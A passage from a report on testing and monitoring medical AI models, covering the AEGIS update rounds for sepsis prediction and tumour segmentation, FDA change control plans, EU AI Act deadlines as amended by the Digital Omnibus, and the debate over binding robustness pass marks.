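In round 10, average measures hid a large rise in missed sepsis cases. The AUC was 0.912, only slightly below the original 0.922. If 8.8% of the patients in the fixed set had sepsis, as in the first training set, overall accuracy rose from about 91% to 95%. But the model missed about 205 of the roughly 360 patients with sepsis, compared with 99 at the start.

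Round 8 is harder to justify because its sensitivity was lower than in round 7 and 2.6 points below the first version's. By the stated rule, it should also have gone to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues say the full system defers this comparison, but the decision rules in their article don't include this exception. They argue that an alarm about the old version strengthens the case for replacing it, but that is reasonable only if the replacement is better, which a hospital would want a clinician to confirm.

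The team designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so these rounds mainly test whether the software follows its rules. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs that have changed significantly, and a score of 30% triggers a warning. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than those from the first, but none reached 30%. With 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and with 500, all of them did. There were no false warnings in 100 batches from the first hospital at any size. A unit with 100 patients a week would therefore need about five weeks of data, or a lower threshold, to detect this difference reliably.

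The other task was outlining brain tumours on MRI, where AEGIS could only approve or reject each version of the model. The fixed set held scans of 200 patients who had already been treated. The model first trained on similar scans, then from round 7 also on scans taken before surgery. Between rounds 7 and 11, its Dice score on new scans from before surgery rose from 0.892 to 0.931, while its score on the fixed set fell from 0.742 to 0.707. Each new batch contained different patients, so some of the rise may come from easier scans. The average of the two scores would have risen slightly, from 0.817 to 0.819. AEGIS rejected every version from round 8 onwards because each scored below the last approved one on the fixed set.

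That rule allowed no loss, so it could reject a version because of chance variation. But if small losses are allowed, they can add up. If AEGIS had accepted a drop of up to 0.02 from the last approved version, it would have approved all five rejected versions in turn, and the score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698. A hospital should therefore compare each update with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

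AEGIS measures drift and overall performance, so it would not detect worse performance on images with metal streaks unless someone added that test. A hospital could make each line of its robustness specification a separate safety minimum, so that a failure on any line would block the update. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and have not tested the system in a working hospital.

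### Updates planned in advance

Makers usually lock a model once a regulator has authorised it, and a significant change can require a new application. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future updates in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without applying again. According to Afdideh and colleagues, a plan has three parts, illustrated here with the copilot.

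| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the copilot on scans from a fifth vendor |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests and pass marks for each new version |
| Impact assessment | Possible harms, such as worse reports on the other four vendors' scans, and how the tests would reveal them |

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020. The FDA issued its final guidance, which is not binding, in August 2025.

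A plan makes it harder to relax a pass mark after a disappointing result. It also makes the choice of tests more important, because the FDA won't review each update. If the copilot's plan required only that average accuracy not fall, the update that did worse on metal streaks would be released to hospitals without further review.

The European Union has no full equivalent. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the law, defines this as a change that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A maker can therefore document some updates in advance. But medical devices must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation, which has no matching provision.

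### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act cover most of the subjects discussed so far:

- **Article 15** requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system.
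- **Article 72** requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* lists the old and new dates, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms the new ones from the final law.

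| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Most medical AI falls in the first row. A few low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk rules. The earlier date could apply to some software, because Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 72 should have no practical effect on medical devices before the same date.

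Products already on sale get further relief. According to Cuatrecasas, a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage makers from fixing robustness faults if the repair would count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties.

The duties may also be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers don't have to duplicate work. It may limit the duties in Articles 14 and 15 on this basis, but not those in Article 72. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Until any of this takes effect, the Medical Devices Regulation still requires makers to monitor their products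 after sale.

### What US regulators ask for

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for applications. The comment period closed on 19 October.

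The paper proposes that makers test the finished product as configured for use, not only the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas for testing, which combine general and domain-specific tests much as a robustness specification does. The robustness area consists mostly of general tests, such as repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations. Other areas require medical knowledge, including drug interactions, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and recognising an emergency. Another covers patient groups, dialects and accents. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.

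After approval, a maker might rerun the same tests against the original thresholds, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Innolitics, which sells services to makers, strongly favours this, partly because it would save them money. Monitoring catches faults that nobody foresaw, but patients bear the risk until it does, and hospitals still lack settled methods for it. Accepting more uncertainty would be safer for a tool whose errors do little harm than for one that rules out brain bleeds.

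The FDA is also paying for evidence from hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to track AI devices in clinical use. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of performance data from their devices and publish the results in an online monitoring tool. It will also test selected devices by hand. If ECRI runs robustness tests on the devices it follows in hospitals, it could supply the missing comparison between test scores and performance in use. The announcement does not name the devices or the performance measures.

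Some clinical AI comes built into electronic health record software. From 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 required makers of certified record software to show users how any predictive tools supplied with it were built and tested. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them in a purchase. The original rule required disclosure but set no minimum performance for the tools.

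### Which tests, and which pass marks

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's paper specifies which perturbations a product must withstand, how strong they should be or how much performance it may lose. The Act leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely to technical standards, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late preparation of those standards as one reason for the delay. The FDA's paper would scale the evidence to the risk, but Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much testing each level of risk would need. Makers would set their acceptance criteria in advance, so they could not change them later, but they could still choose criteria that are easy to meet.

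Afdideh and colleagues find that neither the US nor the EU framework specifies which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the previous version, how large a loss is acceptable, or how to detect drift.

One argument for binding test lists is that makers publish little evidence without them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that industry led 32 of the 34 trials, and that the study recommends requiring tr ​registration before clearance. These figures cover clinical trials, so they don't show how many makers ran robustness tests privately, though hospitals can't use results that makers don't share.

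A common list of tests would also make results from different makers comparable. Small hospitals would benefit most, because few can afford to build their own tests.

The strongest argument against binding pass marks is that nobody yet knows which test scores predict harm in hospitals. A regulator that allowed a loss of 5 points on blurred scans, for example, would be guessing at a safe limit. If the limit were too strict, it could keep out a product that would help patients. Hospitals that would otherwise have tested the product themselves could also be falsely reassured by a limit that was too lenient.

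Legal lists can also go out of date. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and took six years to issue final guidance on change control plans. A list written in 2019 would not have covered AI scribes that run on large language models. The FDA's own paper also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

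Industry groups object to the cost of overlapping rules. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and device law. The trade body had lobbied for a single set of rules and has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but duplicate paperwork does take up staff time that a small manufacturer could spend on testing.

Most of these objections apply more to fixed pass marks than to a duty to test and publish. A regulator could require every maker to report results for a short list of common faults, including the severity of each fault and the number of cases tested, and let hospitals decide what drop in performance they can accept. A professional body could revise the list each year and keep some of the test cases hidden. Makers would still train for the list, and a hospital might mistake a published score for proof of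 safety, so it would still need to test on its own scanners and patients.

Binding pass marks are easier to defend for a few errors that are clearly dangerous in any setting, such as swapping left and right or multiplying a dose by ten. Regulators know that these errors can seriously harm patients without needing a year of hospital data.
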